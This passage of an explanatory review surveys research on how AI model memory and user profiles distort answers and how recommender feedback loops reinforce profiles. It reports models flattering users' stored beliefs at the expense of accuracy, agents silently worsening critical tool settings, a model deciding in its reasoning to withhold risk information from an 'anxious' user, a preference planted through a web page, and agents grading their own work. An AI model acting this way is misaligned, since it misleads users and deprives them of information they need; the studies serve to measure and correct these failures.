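Most of RPEval's requests are ones where a preference might plausibly matter. Hu and colleagues also tested questions where it clearly doesn't. Their benchmark, OP-Bench, has 1,700 questions for 20 speakers from an existing collection of long conversations. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, such as when a user who often talks about cooking asks how the web protocols HTTP and HTTPS differ. Others sound related to the user's interests but aren't about them. A third group covers different aspects of one interest, to test whether the assistant keeps giving much the same answer.

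The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with different memory systems. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The last column comes from a separate test of how well each system recalls past conversations.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Seemingly related questions | Variety of answers | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | not tested |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 48.7 |
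| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 6.1 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 56.8 |

An assistant with no memory gets near-perfect scores in the first two columns because it has no personal details to insert. Among the memory systems, simple retrieval lowered scores the least, while MEMOS and MemU, which build summaries and portraits of the user, lowered them more. Mem0 scored badly even though it remembered very little in this test. Across all the models, adding memory lowered the overall OP-Bench score by 26 to 61 percent.

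Pulipaka and colleagues studied *cross-domain leakage*, in which an entry about one area of life distorts an answer about another. Their benchmark, PersistBench, gives the model between 4 and 16 memories and then a question. In 200 of its 500 cases, these include memories from a different area than the question that shouldn't affect the answer. The median model of the 18 tested failed 53 percent of these cases. GPT-5.2 failed 4 percent, and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 failed 91 percent. Leakage was worst when the memories were about education and formative experiences and the question was about health.

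These rates are much higher than a typical user would see. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, generated three answers to each question, and counted a case as a failure if any answer was bad. When they swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Most personal details therefore do little harm in most conversations, and the risk comes from particular memories that share a theme or a phrase with the question.

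### Agreement induced by memory

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Usually the model agrees with something the user has just said, but with memory it can also defer to a belief from months ago that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. For instance, if a profile records that someone considers themselves a gifted stock-picker, the assistant may lean towards stock-picking even when they ask a neutral question about how it compares with buying an index fund.

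PersistBench has 200 cases of this kind, with objective questions that don't invite agreement. The median failure rate was 97.8 percent, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59 percent of the cases. Failure rates were highest on questions about money and the user's identity. These figures are inflated in the same way as those for leakage, but memory clearly contributed, because failures fell substantially without it.

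OP-Bench reports results in the same direction without searching for the worst cases. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting users' factual errors when it had no memory, and between 38 and 45 with memory. Hu and colleagues also had users refer to past events that never happened. The model's score on this test fell from 68 without memory to between 22 and 27 with it, even though a record of the past should help an assistant catch such claims.

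An entry such as "believes he is a gifted stock-picker" may be true about the user, but the model goes wrong when it treats the entry as evidence about the stock market. OpenAI's *Model Spec* doesn't allow a user's history to make answers less truthful in this way.

### Preferences that change what an agent does

When an agent calls a tool, it fills in settings that the user may never see. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) tested whether personal habits affect these settings in professional work. In one scenario, a user who skims novels asks an agent to merge a large product catalogue. The tool can check the data in "quick" or "comprehensive" mode, and the user's habit of skimming novels is not a good reason to choose "quick".

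The benchmark has 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The memories reflect one of five traits, such as impatience or thrift, through stories from private life. To separate the effect of the trait from the effect of having any memories at all, each scenario also has a set of neutral memories of the same length and style. For each set, the researchers calculated

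r = critical settings that moved to a worse value / all critical settings,

counting movement from the agent's choices with no memories. They defined drift as Δ = r_b − r_n, where r_b is the rate with biased memories and r_n the rate with neutral ones.

All eight models drifted. Depending on the model, neutral memories worsened 5 to 12 percent of the critical settings, and biased memories worsened 38 to 83 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted most, from 5 percent with neutral memories to 83 percent with biased ones, and Llama 3.3 70B drifted least, from 5 to 38 percent. When the researchers let the models reply in ordinary conversation, six of the seven tested asked for clarification in about a tenth of cases or fewer.

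A few biased entries can be enough to make a model worsen settings. The researchers varied the share of biased memories in the 21 scenarios about impatience. Gemini 3.1 Pro worsened 7 percent of the settings when all the memories were neutral and 88 percent when a quarter were biased, the smallest biased share tested. Larger shares hardly raised the rate. GPT-5.4 responded more gradually, reaching 31 percent when every memory was biased.

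Dabas and colleagues designed the benchmark as a worst case. They rewrote each scenario several times to increase the drift, and many memories ended up sharing words with the tool's settings. When they paired the memories with different scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini still showed 85 percent of its original drift and GPT-5.4 showed 41 percent. So the shared words explain part of the drift, but the trait also contributes to it.

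Real tools have similar settings. A scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10 percent as vulnerable. The researchers then tried to cause drift in copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, the agent made a new software project public when it should have been private, which would have exposed code covered by health privacy law.

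The study also offers direct evidence that models treat users' habits as instructions. The researchers measured how Llama's internal activity changed when they instructed it to favour speed, for example, in every tool call. Stories about an impatient user shifted its activity in the same direction. Shifting the activity in the opposite direction restored the right setting in 49 of 66 calls that had drifted from it.

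### What a preference for short answers removes

A preference can also do harm when it does apply. Someone who has asked for short answers presumably wants them on most subjects, but probably wasn't thinking of safety warnings. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 everyday decisions on subjects such as health, money, law and home safety. Each has a few saved facts about the user, a question, and two or three critical items the user needs to know. In one, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer must warn them about carbon monoxide.

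Five inexpensive models answered each question twice with only the facts in memory and twice with the line "Prefers short, simple answers" added. Two other models graded the answers, and an item counted as missing only if both marked it absent.

| Model | Answers missing a critical item, facts only | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
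| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Depending on the model, between 78 and 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A user can't easily detect such a gap, because every sentence in the answer may be true. Most of the omissions occurred because the answers were shorter. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38, and across the models, answers of equal length were only slightly more likely to miss a critical item when memory contained a preference for brevity or a note about anxiety. A short answer can still be useful. In the generator case, Gemini once told the user in 23 words to keep the machine at least 20 feet from the house, though it left out the reason.

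The same line led some models to choose for the user when the choice depended on the user's own priorities. Twenty of the scenarios involved such a choice, for example between term and whole life insurance. The models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when memory held only facts, but with the line added, Gemini did so in 38 percent of answers and DeepSeek in 33 percent. Cahyono also found that some models saved a similar preference from a line planted in a web page and then left critical information out of later answers.

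In another condition, the models wrote the notes themselves. During a chat about something like organising a garage, the user remarked that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Four models recorded this in at least 99 percent of cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 78 percent. GPT-6 Luna's note began "The user gets anxious easily" and recommended gentle, reassuring language. A remark about one kind of task had become a general description of the user, which would be included in later conversations on any subject.

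Four of the five models then missed more critical items than they did with facts alone. The remark may not have been the cause, because only DeepSeek missed clearly more items, by 8 percentage points, than it did with notes from the same chat that left the remark out. In a separate test where memory described the user as anxious, DeepSeek's written reasoning often included a decision to withhold information for the user's sake. In a case about buying a house near a river, the reasoning included a plan to avoid numbers, and the answer didn't mention that flood insurance usually starts only after 30 days.

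Cahyono's remedy has two stages. The model first uses only the question and the facts about the user's situation to list one to three points the user must know. It then sees the user's preferences and writes a short answer that must include those points, plus a line saying that more detail is available. The user's garage can therefore affect what the answer contains, but their preference for brevity affects only how it is written.

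The test of this remedy put more pressure on the model than a single saved line would. Memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user's question also asked the model to keep things simple. The table compares the two-stage method with a one-line instruction not to leave out important information and to mention any omitted details.

| Model | Missing a critical item, no remedy | One-line instruction | Two stages |
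|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Both remedies cut unannounced omissions to 8 percent of answers or fewer. The instruction did this mainly by adding notices that something was missing, while the two-stage method restored more of the content. Even with the two-stage method, every model omitted more than it did with facts alone.

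The study doesn't show that the omissions hurt anyone. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, about a fifth of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every memory condition. A capable model can fill the gaps from its own knowledge, but a worried homeowner in a storm may not be able to. Language models also wrote and checked the list of critical items, and one non-expert reviewed the final selection.

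### Preferences that assistants store and do not use

Assistants also fail to use memory when they should, so using it as little as possible may not be the best solution. In *Know It, Act on It*, which includes the assistant that recommended peanuts to a user with a peanut allergy, Feng and colleagues tested 1,000 preferences in two ways. For each one, they asked the assistant a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In a separate session, they gave it a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. The assistant passed the second test if its answer took more account of the preference than the same model's answer without memory.

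GPT-4o could state 99 percent of the preferences that users had declared outright, but it acted on only 38 percent of those. When GPT-4o-mini read the whole history, it acted on 16 percent of the preferences it remembered, compared with 55 percent when Mem0 extracted the facts for it. So the form in which a model receives a preference affects whether the model acts on it. The assistants were least likely to act on preferences related to health and therapy, where a lapse could do the most harm.

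### When people want memory used

*Know It, Act on It* counts an answer as better if it reflects the user's preference, and OP-Bench penalises answers for unnecessary personal details, but neither used judgments from the people whose details were involved. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did, using 87 participants' own recent ChatGPT questions and profiles drawn from their chats and daily lives. Participants compared two answers from the same model, one written with their memories and one without, and chose the one they would rather receive.

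Each model received one of three instructions: to use memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer, when they were relevant, or whenever possible.

| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when clearly useful | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

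Participants liked memory less the more the model used it. Under the middle instruction, they preferred the version with memory to the one without for Claude Opus 5 (48 to 37 percent) and GPT-5.2 (44 to 35 percent), but preferred the version without memory for Gemini 3.1 Pro (60 to 31 percent). They tended to favour answers with memory when the memories were relevant and supported what the answer assumed about the participant, and unwarranted assumptions counted against an answer.

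The researchers chose questions where memory made a large difference to the answer, so the table doesn't show how people feel about memory in an average chat. Preferences were also somewhat unstable. When ten participants repeated some of their choices three days later, they favoured the same answer 68 percent of the time.

The study also raises doubts about how developers measure personalization. In the pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67 percent of the time, and a widely used scoring model that had access to the memories chose it 81 percent of the time. Developers often use such judges to compare and train assistants, and an assistant trained to score well with these judges will probably learn to bring up personal details more often than its users want.

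### Why a cure for one failure can worsen the other

A common defence is to filter the profile so the model sees only entries related to the request. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this by keeping only entries whose similarity score was above a threshold. The table shows average failure rates as they raised the threshold from 0 to 60 percent.

| Type of failure | No threshold | 60 percent threshold |
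|---|---|---|
| Leakage between areas of life | 50% | 0% |
| Agreement induced by memory | 88% | 14% |
| Not using a helpful memory | 20% | 97% |

The strict filter stopped leakage by removing almost all entries, including ones that users needed. A language model used as the filter removed fewer entries. It reduced leakage from 50 to 31 percent and raised failures to use helpful memories from 19 to 27 percent, but it hardly affected sycophancy. A belief about investing is relevant to a question about investing, so a filter that tests for relevance keeps it.

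Useful entries can also look irrelevant. Dabas and colleagues give the example of a user who follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer. That entry matters for planning meals because it implies that the user is vegetarian, but it doesn't mention food. On 50 cases that needed this kind of inference, a filter based on a small language model kept 61 percent of the relevant entries and let through 10 percent of the irrelevant ones.

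Even that 10 percent is a problem, because most of a profile is irrelevant to any one request. Suppose a profile has 20 entries and only one matters for the current question. On average, this filter would pass 0.61 relevant entries and 19 × 0.103 ≈ 1.96 irrelevant ones, or about three irrelevant entries for each relevant one. A stricter filter would pass fewer irrelevant entries, but it would also lose the relevant one more often.

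Instructions involve a similar trade-off. Telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced both harmful and helpful uses of memory on PersistBench. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model answered. Some improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20 percent but often lowered recall, by as much as 8.5 percent. Others left recall intact but improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7 percent.

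The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because some models are better at judging which memories apply. In PersistBench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use helpful memories in 2 percent of cases and leaked in 18 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick failed in 59 percent of cases on both measures. RP-Reasoner also helped GPT-4.1 ignore irrelevant preferences, and the model still followed the ones it had to almost as well. A filter could also weigh the harm each mistake could do, so that it lets through an allergy more readily than a taste in music.

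## How acting on a profile produces evidence for it

Acting on a profile entry can strengthen it, because the system may record the user's reaction as new evidence even if nothing about the user has changed. Most research on this loop concerns recommender systems, which learn from clicks on the items they recommend.

### How one evening can become a preference

Suppose a user likes two topics, A and B, equally. One evening they happen to read four articles about A and one about B, and a news app builds its profile from these counts. The app shows each topic in proportion to its count, so the next article has a 4/5 chance of being about A. The user is equally likely to click on an article they see whether it is about A or B, and each click adds one to that topic's count.

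If A has a of the n clicks so far, the chance that the next click goes to A is a/n. The expected share of A after that click is

(a + a/n) / (n + 1) = a/n.

On average, then, the app never corrects the chance result of the first evening. In a single run, the share of A can drift either way, but it drifts less over time because one click changes a share based on 500 clicks much less than a share based on five. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Although the user's taste never changes, the share of A eventually settles at a value x that differs from run to run, with a probability density of 4x³ and a mean of 0.8. The chance that it settles below one half is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, so the profile ends up favouring A about 94 percent of the time. In about a third of runs, A gets more than 90 percent of the clicks.

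Collecting more clicks makes the profile look more certain without making it more accurate, because the clicks mostly reflect what the app showed. The app can correct for this by dividing the clicks on each topic by the number of articles it showed on that topic. Suppose the user clicks on 30 percent of the articles they see, whatever the topic. If the app shows 800 articles about A and 200 about B, the user will click on about 240 articles about A and 60 about B. A gets four times as many clicks as B, but both topics have a click rate of about 30 percent.

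The app can get the same result by weighting each click by one over the probability that it showed that topic. A click on A then counts for 1.25 and a click on B for 5, so each topic totals 300. Researchers call this propensity weighting, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) survey many such corrections in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*. They also warn against treating an unclicked item as rejected, since the user may never have seen it.

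The correction works only if the app keeps showing B. If it shows B five times, there is a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) that the user never clicks. If the app then drops B because its click rate is zero, it will never collect the clicks that would correct the estimate. Showing B very rarely is little better, because each click then carries a huge weight and the estimate varies widely. Chen and colleagues therefore list another way to break the loop, showing some items at random and learning from the responses.

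### Drift without a change of taste

In the two-topic example, the profile and the user's reading change, but the user's preferences do not. Writers on "filter bubbles" often treat changes in these three things as one, although they need different remedies. Better statistics can repair a profile that has drifted. If the user's reading has narrowed, the system also has to show them other things. If the user's preferences have changed, a more accurate profile won't reverse that, because it would record the new taste.

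Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated profile drift in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They started with a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender suggested films to every user, and the simulation added picks from those suggestions to the user's profile. The recommender then learned from the enlarged profiles.

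The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), to measure how far each user's mix of genres had moved from its starting point. The divergence is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they differ. It rose over the 20 rounds under all three recommendation methods. Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings. Their profiles moved further than men's, and moved towards the mix of the whole, mostly male, population.

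Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the system's representation of people's tastes had changed. The simulated users also could not turn down a genre they disliked, because the chance of picking a film depended only on its place in the list. Real users can refuse, so their profiles would probably drift more slowly.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) also held tastes fixed but studied what people consumed. Simulated users chose one item at a time, based on its position in the list and how much they expected to like it. An item in tenth place got about 16 percent of the weight it would have had in first place. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with random suggestions and with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

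For each pair of similar users, the researchers divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one had consumed, then compared this overlap with the same pair's overlap under the ideal recommender. When the recommenders learned from the data only once, similar users became slightly too alike for a while and then recovered. When the recommenders kept relearning from choices they had influenced, all four made users more alike than the ideal one did. The effect grew with each cycle, without a matching increase in how much users liked what they consumed.

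Some users lost more than others, and they tended to be the ones who had become more like their neighbours. These users already knew, on average, 98 percent of an item's value to them before choosing, so they probably lost out because good items were too far down the list. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the data to allow for the influence of the recommendations, which made users better off and less alike.

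### Models in which tastes change

In some theoretical models, recommendations change what the user wants. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item a at time t as a number μ_t(a), which is positive if they like the item and negative if they don't. Each time the system shows the item, the user's response can change this number. For instance, a click might raise it and an ignored suggestion might lower it.

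Jiang and colleagues then ask how far a user's interests can move from where they started, a distance they write as ‖μ_t − μ_0‖. Interests are *weakly degenerate* if this distance is certain to exceed any given limit at some point, even if it later shrinks. They are *strongly degenerate* if the distance tends to infinity, so that it eventually stays above any given limit.

For an item that the system shows again and again, weak degeneracy requires only that a user's interest can always rise further when it is above some level and always fall further when it is below that level. Even someone whose interest usually returns to normal meets this condition if random shocks can always push it further from normal. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence that a recommender traps anyone.

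Strong degeneracy is closer to what people mean by a rabbit hole. It also requires that each step has a limited size and that, once interest is extreme enough, it keeps moving outwards by at least some fixed amount on average. A simple version of the model shows how much depends on this:

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) μ_t + b.

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, it increases more than a hundredfold in 50 showings. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, however often the system shows the item. The value of k is an empirical fact about people, so it can't be derived mathematically.

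Jiang and colleagues set up their simulations so that users' interests were certain to become extreme, then compared how fast this happened under different recommenders. Each recommender showed five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Interests became extreme fastest under the recommender that knew them exactly, more slowly under those that had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random suggestions. Under all but random suggestions, the user's strongest interests and the items shown quickly narrowed to the same five.

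So better prediction made the drift worse. For the recommender with exact information, a little random noise made it even worse, because the noise uncovered items whose appeal grew faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Continually adding new items stopped the drift for the recommenders that explored, though one needed new items faster than the others. The drift continued for those that started with information about which items to push.

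Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a taste as a direction instead of an amount. The user is a vector p of length 1, each item is a vector q of length 1, and the user's liking for the item is p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After the user sees the item, their taste becomes

p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how easily it moves. Items the user likes pull their taste closer, and items they dislike push it away.

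Each time the system shows a user the same item, the tangent of the angle between the user's taste and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a user whose liking starts at 0.5 reaches 0.83 after ten showings and 0.995 after 30. The system can therefore get excellent ratings by repeating something the user mildly likes, while learning almost nothing else about them. Users with different tastes who keep seeing the same item all converge on it, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*. They also show that if the system already knows a user's taste and the available items are varied enough, a carefully chosen random mix of items can keep that taste close to where it began.

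People can get sick of a song they hear too often, so 30 repetitions may not make them like it more. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations. They note that boredom works against the loop, but they leave it out of their model. Boredom corresponds to a negative k in the equation from Jiang and colleagues. In the two-topic example, a reader who tired of A would click on it less often, and the counts would drift back towards B. Boredom counteracts the loop less when the system can vary the items and keep the theme, since someone who is sick of one song may still want more of the same genre.

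Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a recommender that assumes users' tastes are fixed, even though its suggestions change them. Under certain conditions, it still learned users' current preferences, some of which its suggestions had partly shaped. The more it relied on its current best guess instead of trying other items, the more it could polarize its users.

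Ignoring this influence can also make a safeguard ineffective. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that never suggests harmful items, though users can find them elsewhere. If tastes are fixed, the recommendations that get the most clicks also do the least harm, because every click on a recommendation keeps the user from looking elsewhere, so adding a penalty for harm changes nothing. But if tastes move towards whatever people choose, a harmless suggestion can make a harmful item more attractive later, and a system that assumes fixed tastes won't account for this. In tests with film data and simulated users, methods that allowed for changing tastes did up to 77 percent better at combining clicks with low harm.

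### Why clicks overstate impulses

Dividing clicks by exposures corrects for what the system showed, but it doesn't show whether the user was glad they clicked. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a party where a guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

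In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's judgment is what counts as the user's real preference. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It has a probability q of still wanting more after each item, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Let v be the average value of an item the considered self wants and W the value of doing something else with the time. The expected number of items viewed is

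1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net value to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each expression covers the time when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps them there. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
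| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Viewing doubles while the value falls to zero. If p rises any further, the considered self will stop opening the app, and viewing will drop from ten items to zero. A platform that measures only viewing time would record steady improvement until the user quits.

The platform could also have reached ten items by offering better material. With p = 0 and q = 0.9, the user again views ten items, but the net value is 10. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell them apart, even if it cares only about its users' welfare, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout. Impulsive appeal isn't always bad, because in some of their examples it comes with items that the considered self also values more.

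A profile entry such as "likes celebrity gossip" can be based on hundreds of clicks, corrected for how often the user was shown gossip, and still describe only what the user can't resist. Acting on the entry makes this worse, because the system then shows the user more gossip and can record more impulsive clicks as evidence.

### Evidence from real services

Clicks on recommendations are also poor evidence of how strongly a service influences its users. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who clicks on a recommended hat while looking at winter gloves. The customer might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier studies counted such clicks and credited recommenders with 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity. The paper argues that these figures are probably too high, possibly by a lot.

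Early field studies gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues (2014), cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that the films MovieLens recommended and the films people watched both became less varied over time. According to Lankireddy and colleagues, the users who followed the recommendations had a good experience, so the narrowing may not have bothered them. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they saw.

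To separate a recommender's influence from its users' choices, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to approximate that viewing. They used the real viewing histories of 125 users, selected from a panel of 87,988 Americans and recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these users, 32 watched mostly centrist news channels and 93 watched various amounts of far-right content.

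For each user, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real user had watched. The others followed fixed rules, taking either the top recommendation in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers repeated the experiment two or three times for most users, producing 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

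On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the accounts that copied the real users. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The homepage had the strongest moderating effect. The researchers looked for the gradual slide towards extremes that critics had described, and found practically no change over the 60 videos. But results for individual videos varied greatly, and the researchers' statistical model explained only 3 to 7 percent of the variation.

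Like the user in the two-topic example, an account that clicks on whatever YouTube puts first has no preference of its own. If YouTube showed videos in proportion to past viewing, such accounts would have stayed about as partisan, on average, as the history they started with. They became more moderate, so YouTube's system must do something other than repeat what the user has watched.

A second experiment measured how long an outdated preference lasts. Accounts watched either 30 or 120 videos from histories dominated by far-right news, then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, however long the earlier history was. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with the longer history. The homepage thus became slower to change as old observations accumulated, while the sidebar behaved as if it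 gave weight only to recent ones. A single service can therefore represent the same person in two ways that go out of date at different speeds.

The study covers only political news on YouTube after the service changed its algorithm in 2019. Its results may not hold for an app like TikTok, where the next video starts without the user picking it from a list. More fundamentally, the researchers treat what the real user went on to watch as a sign of that user's own preference, but the user may have used YouTube for years, and earlier recommendations may have shaped that preference. The experiment measures what happens when the recommender chooses 60 videos for someone, so it can't detect whether the recommender had already changed what that person wanted.

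That change in wants has less evidence from real services than any other part of the loop. Jiang and colleagues, and Dean and Morgenstern, assume it and study its consequences. Chaney and colleagues found more similarity than people's tastes would justify, but this result also comes from simulation, because measuring the excess requires comparison with an ideal recommender that nobody can build. Newer simulations are more detailed. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models to simulate users, each with a profile drawn from a real person's history and a memory of what they have seen. But we can't infer how a person would respond to a twentieth similar recommendation from how a language model does.

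### What carries over to assistants

An assistant can make the same mistake as the news app when it learns from what its user accepts. Suppose it offers three budget hotels and the user books one. By Bayes' rule, the booking should change the odds that the user prefers budget hotels by the ratio

P(books a budget hotel | prefers them) / P(books a budget hotel | has no preference).

If all three hotels an assistant shows are budget hotels and the user is going to book one, the probability of a budget booking is 1 whether or not the user prefers budget hotels. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and the booking is no evidence of the preference. If one of the three is mid-priced, a user with no preference will pick a budget hotel two-thirds of the time, while a user who prefers budget hotels might do so 95 percent of the time. The ratio is then about 1.4, which is weak evidence.

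A system that counts each booking as a confirmation will overestimate how reliable its profile entries are. Under Zhou and colleagues' reliability formula, an entry with one confirmation and no contradictions scores 0.67. Ten accepted suggestions raise it to 0.92, even if the user never saw an alternative. To avoid this, the assistant would have to record which options it offered and whether the entry influenced them, which a note such as "booked a budget hotel in Lyon" leaves out.

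Some features of assistants should weaken the loop. Users usually begin with their own request and can say in words what they want. The assistant may also fail to act on an entry it can recall, as Feng and colleagues found. But an assistant often gives one answer where a news app shows a page of headlines, so the user sees fewer alternatives. Tan and colleagues measured how memory narrows the range of answers, but they didn't track what the user said next or what the system stored.

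Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied the whole loop in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, though for facts about people instead of tastes. They took 300 profiles from US census data, each with 24 attributes such as occupation, income and marital status. A language model played each person through 80 conversations with an assistant. After every conversation, the assistant wrote a summary and added it to a record. In one condition the assistant could read the earlier summaries while it talked, and in the other it couldn't.

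Every five conversations, the researchers had the assistant's model infer the person's attributes from the full record. Because both conditions kept a record, any difference had to come from how memory changed the conversations. The table shows the share of attributes the model inferred correctly at the end, with strongly related attributes given less weight.

| Assistant's model | Could read its memory | Could not |
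|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |

The records from assistants with memory revealed more, even though their conversations were shorter. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later conversation the assistant assumes they work shifts. The user agrees and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. More than a third of the responses by assistants with memory carried forward something from an earlier conversation in this way.

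The timing also suggests that the assistant's replies caused the difference. Users in both conditions revealed attributes at about the same rate in the first conversation, when memory was still empty, and in the opening message of later conversations, before the assistant had replied. In the messages that followed, 18.5 percent revealed the exact value of an attribute when the assistant had memory, compared with 12.1 percent when it didn't.

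To test whether the loop reinforces itself, Kaneko and colleagues continued the conversations for ten more sessions while another model edited the assistant's replies, removing every mention of some randomly chosen attributes. If a mention affected only the user's next message, removing it should reduce what the user revealed only by what that message would have added, which the researchers measured separately. The actual reduction was 2.3 times as large, so each mention had also made later mentions more likely, and those drew out more from the user.

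Most of what the assistants carried forward was correct, so this loop mainly made the record more complete. A user who confirms that they work shifts supplies real evidence, unlike one who picks from three options that are only budget hotels. But when the assistant guesses wrong, users often let the assumption pass, especially if it has little to do with their request. The summary then included it, although the instructions were to record only what the user had said, and the model inferred it again at the next check.

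Refusing to answer didn't reliably help either. In a version where users tried not to reveal their attributes, those without health insurance were more likely to decline to discuss it. After a refusal, the model leaned towards concluding the user was uninsured, which made it more accurate about uninsured people and less accurate about insured people.

A small trial with real people gave similar results. Eight participants each held 30 conversations about their own lives, with the assistant's memory switched on or off every five conversations. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes. Of the 38 times the model first inferred an attribute correctly, 31 came while memory was on, and each participant had more of them with memory on than off. Participants left 80 percent of the assistant's mentions of an attribute uncorrected and confirmed about 11 percent. The researchers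 didn't record the participants' true attributes, so we can't tell how many of the uncorrected mentions were wrong.

Tastes may work differently from attributes such as marital status. People know whether they are married but may be less sure whether they prefer quiet hotels, so they could be less likely to object when an assistant assumes that preference, and the assistant might even persuade them of it. However, a disappointing stay gives them a reason to object, while a wrong guess about their marital status may never affect the task.

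Agents can also build up support for a memory without any user involvement. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that store records of their past work, grade the records themselves and reuse those with high grades. The grade then works like a reward, although nobody has checked whether the work was right. A personal assistant that judged the success of its own recommendations would run the same risk.

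Kaneko and colleagues found that changing the assistant's replies was the best way to weaken the loop. They told two of the models not to state or assume personal attributes, or ask the user to confirm them, unless the user brought them up. The record then revealed about as much as it did without memory, while the replies stayed just as helpful and kept most of their continuity with earlier conversations. Removing personal details from the user's messages or from the stored summaries also reduced what the record revealed, but lost most of that continuity. The difference between the record with memory and without it was smallest when the assistant retrieved only the summaries relevant to the current request, because fewer old details then reached its replies.

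## When the agent changes the preferences it serves

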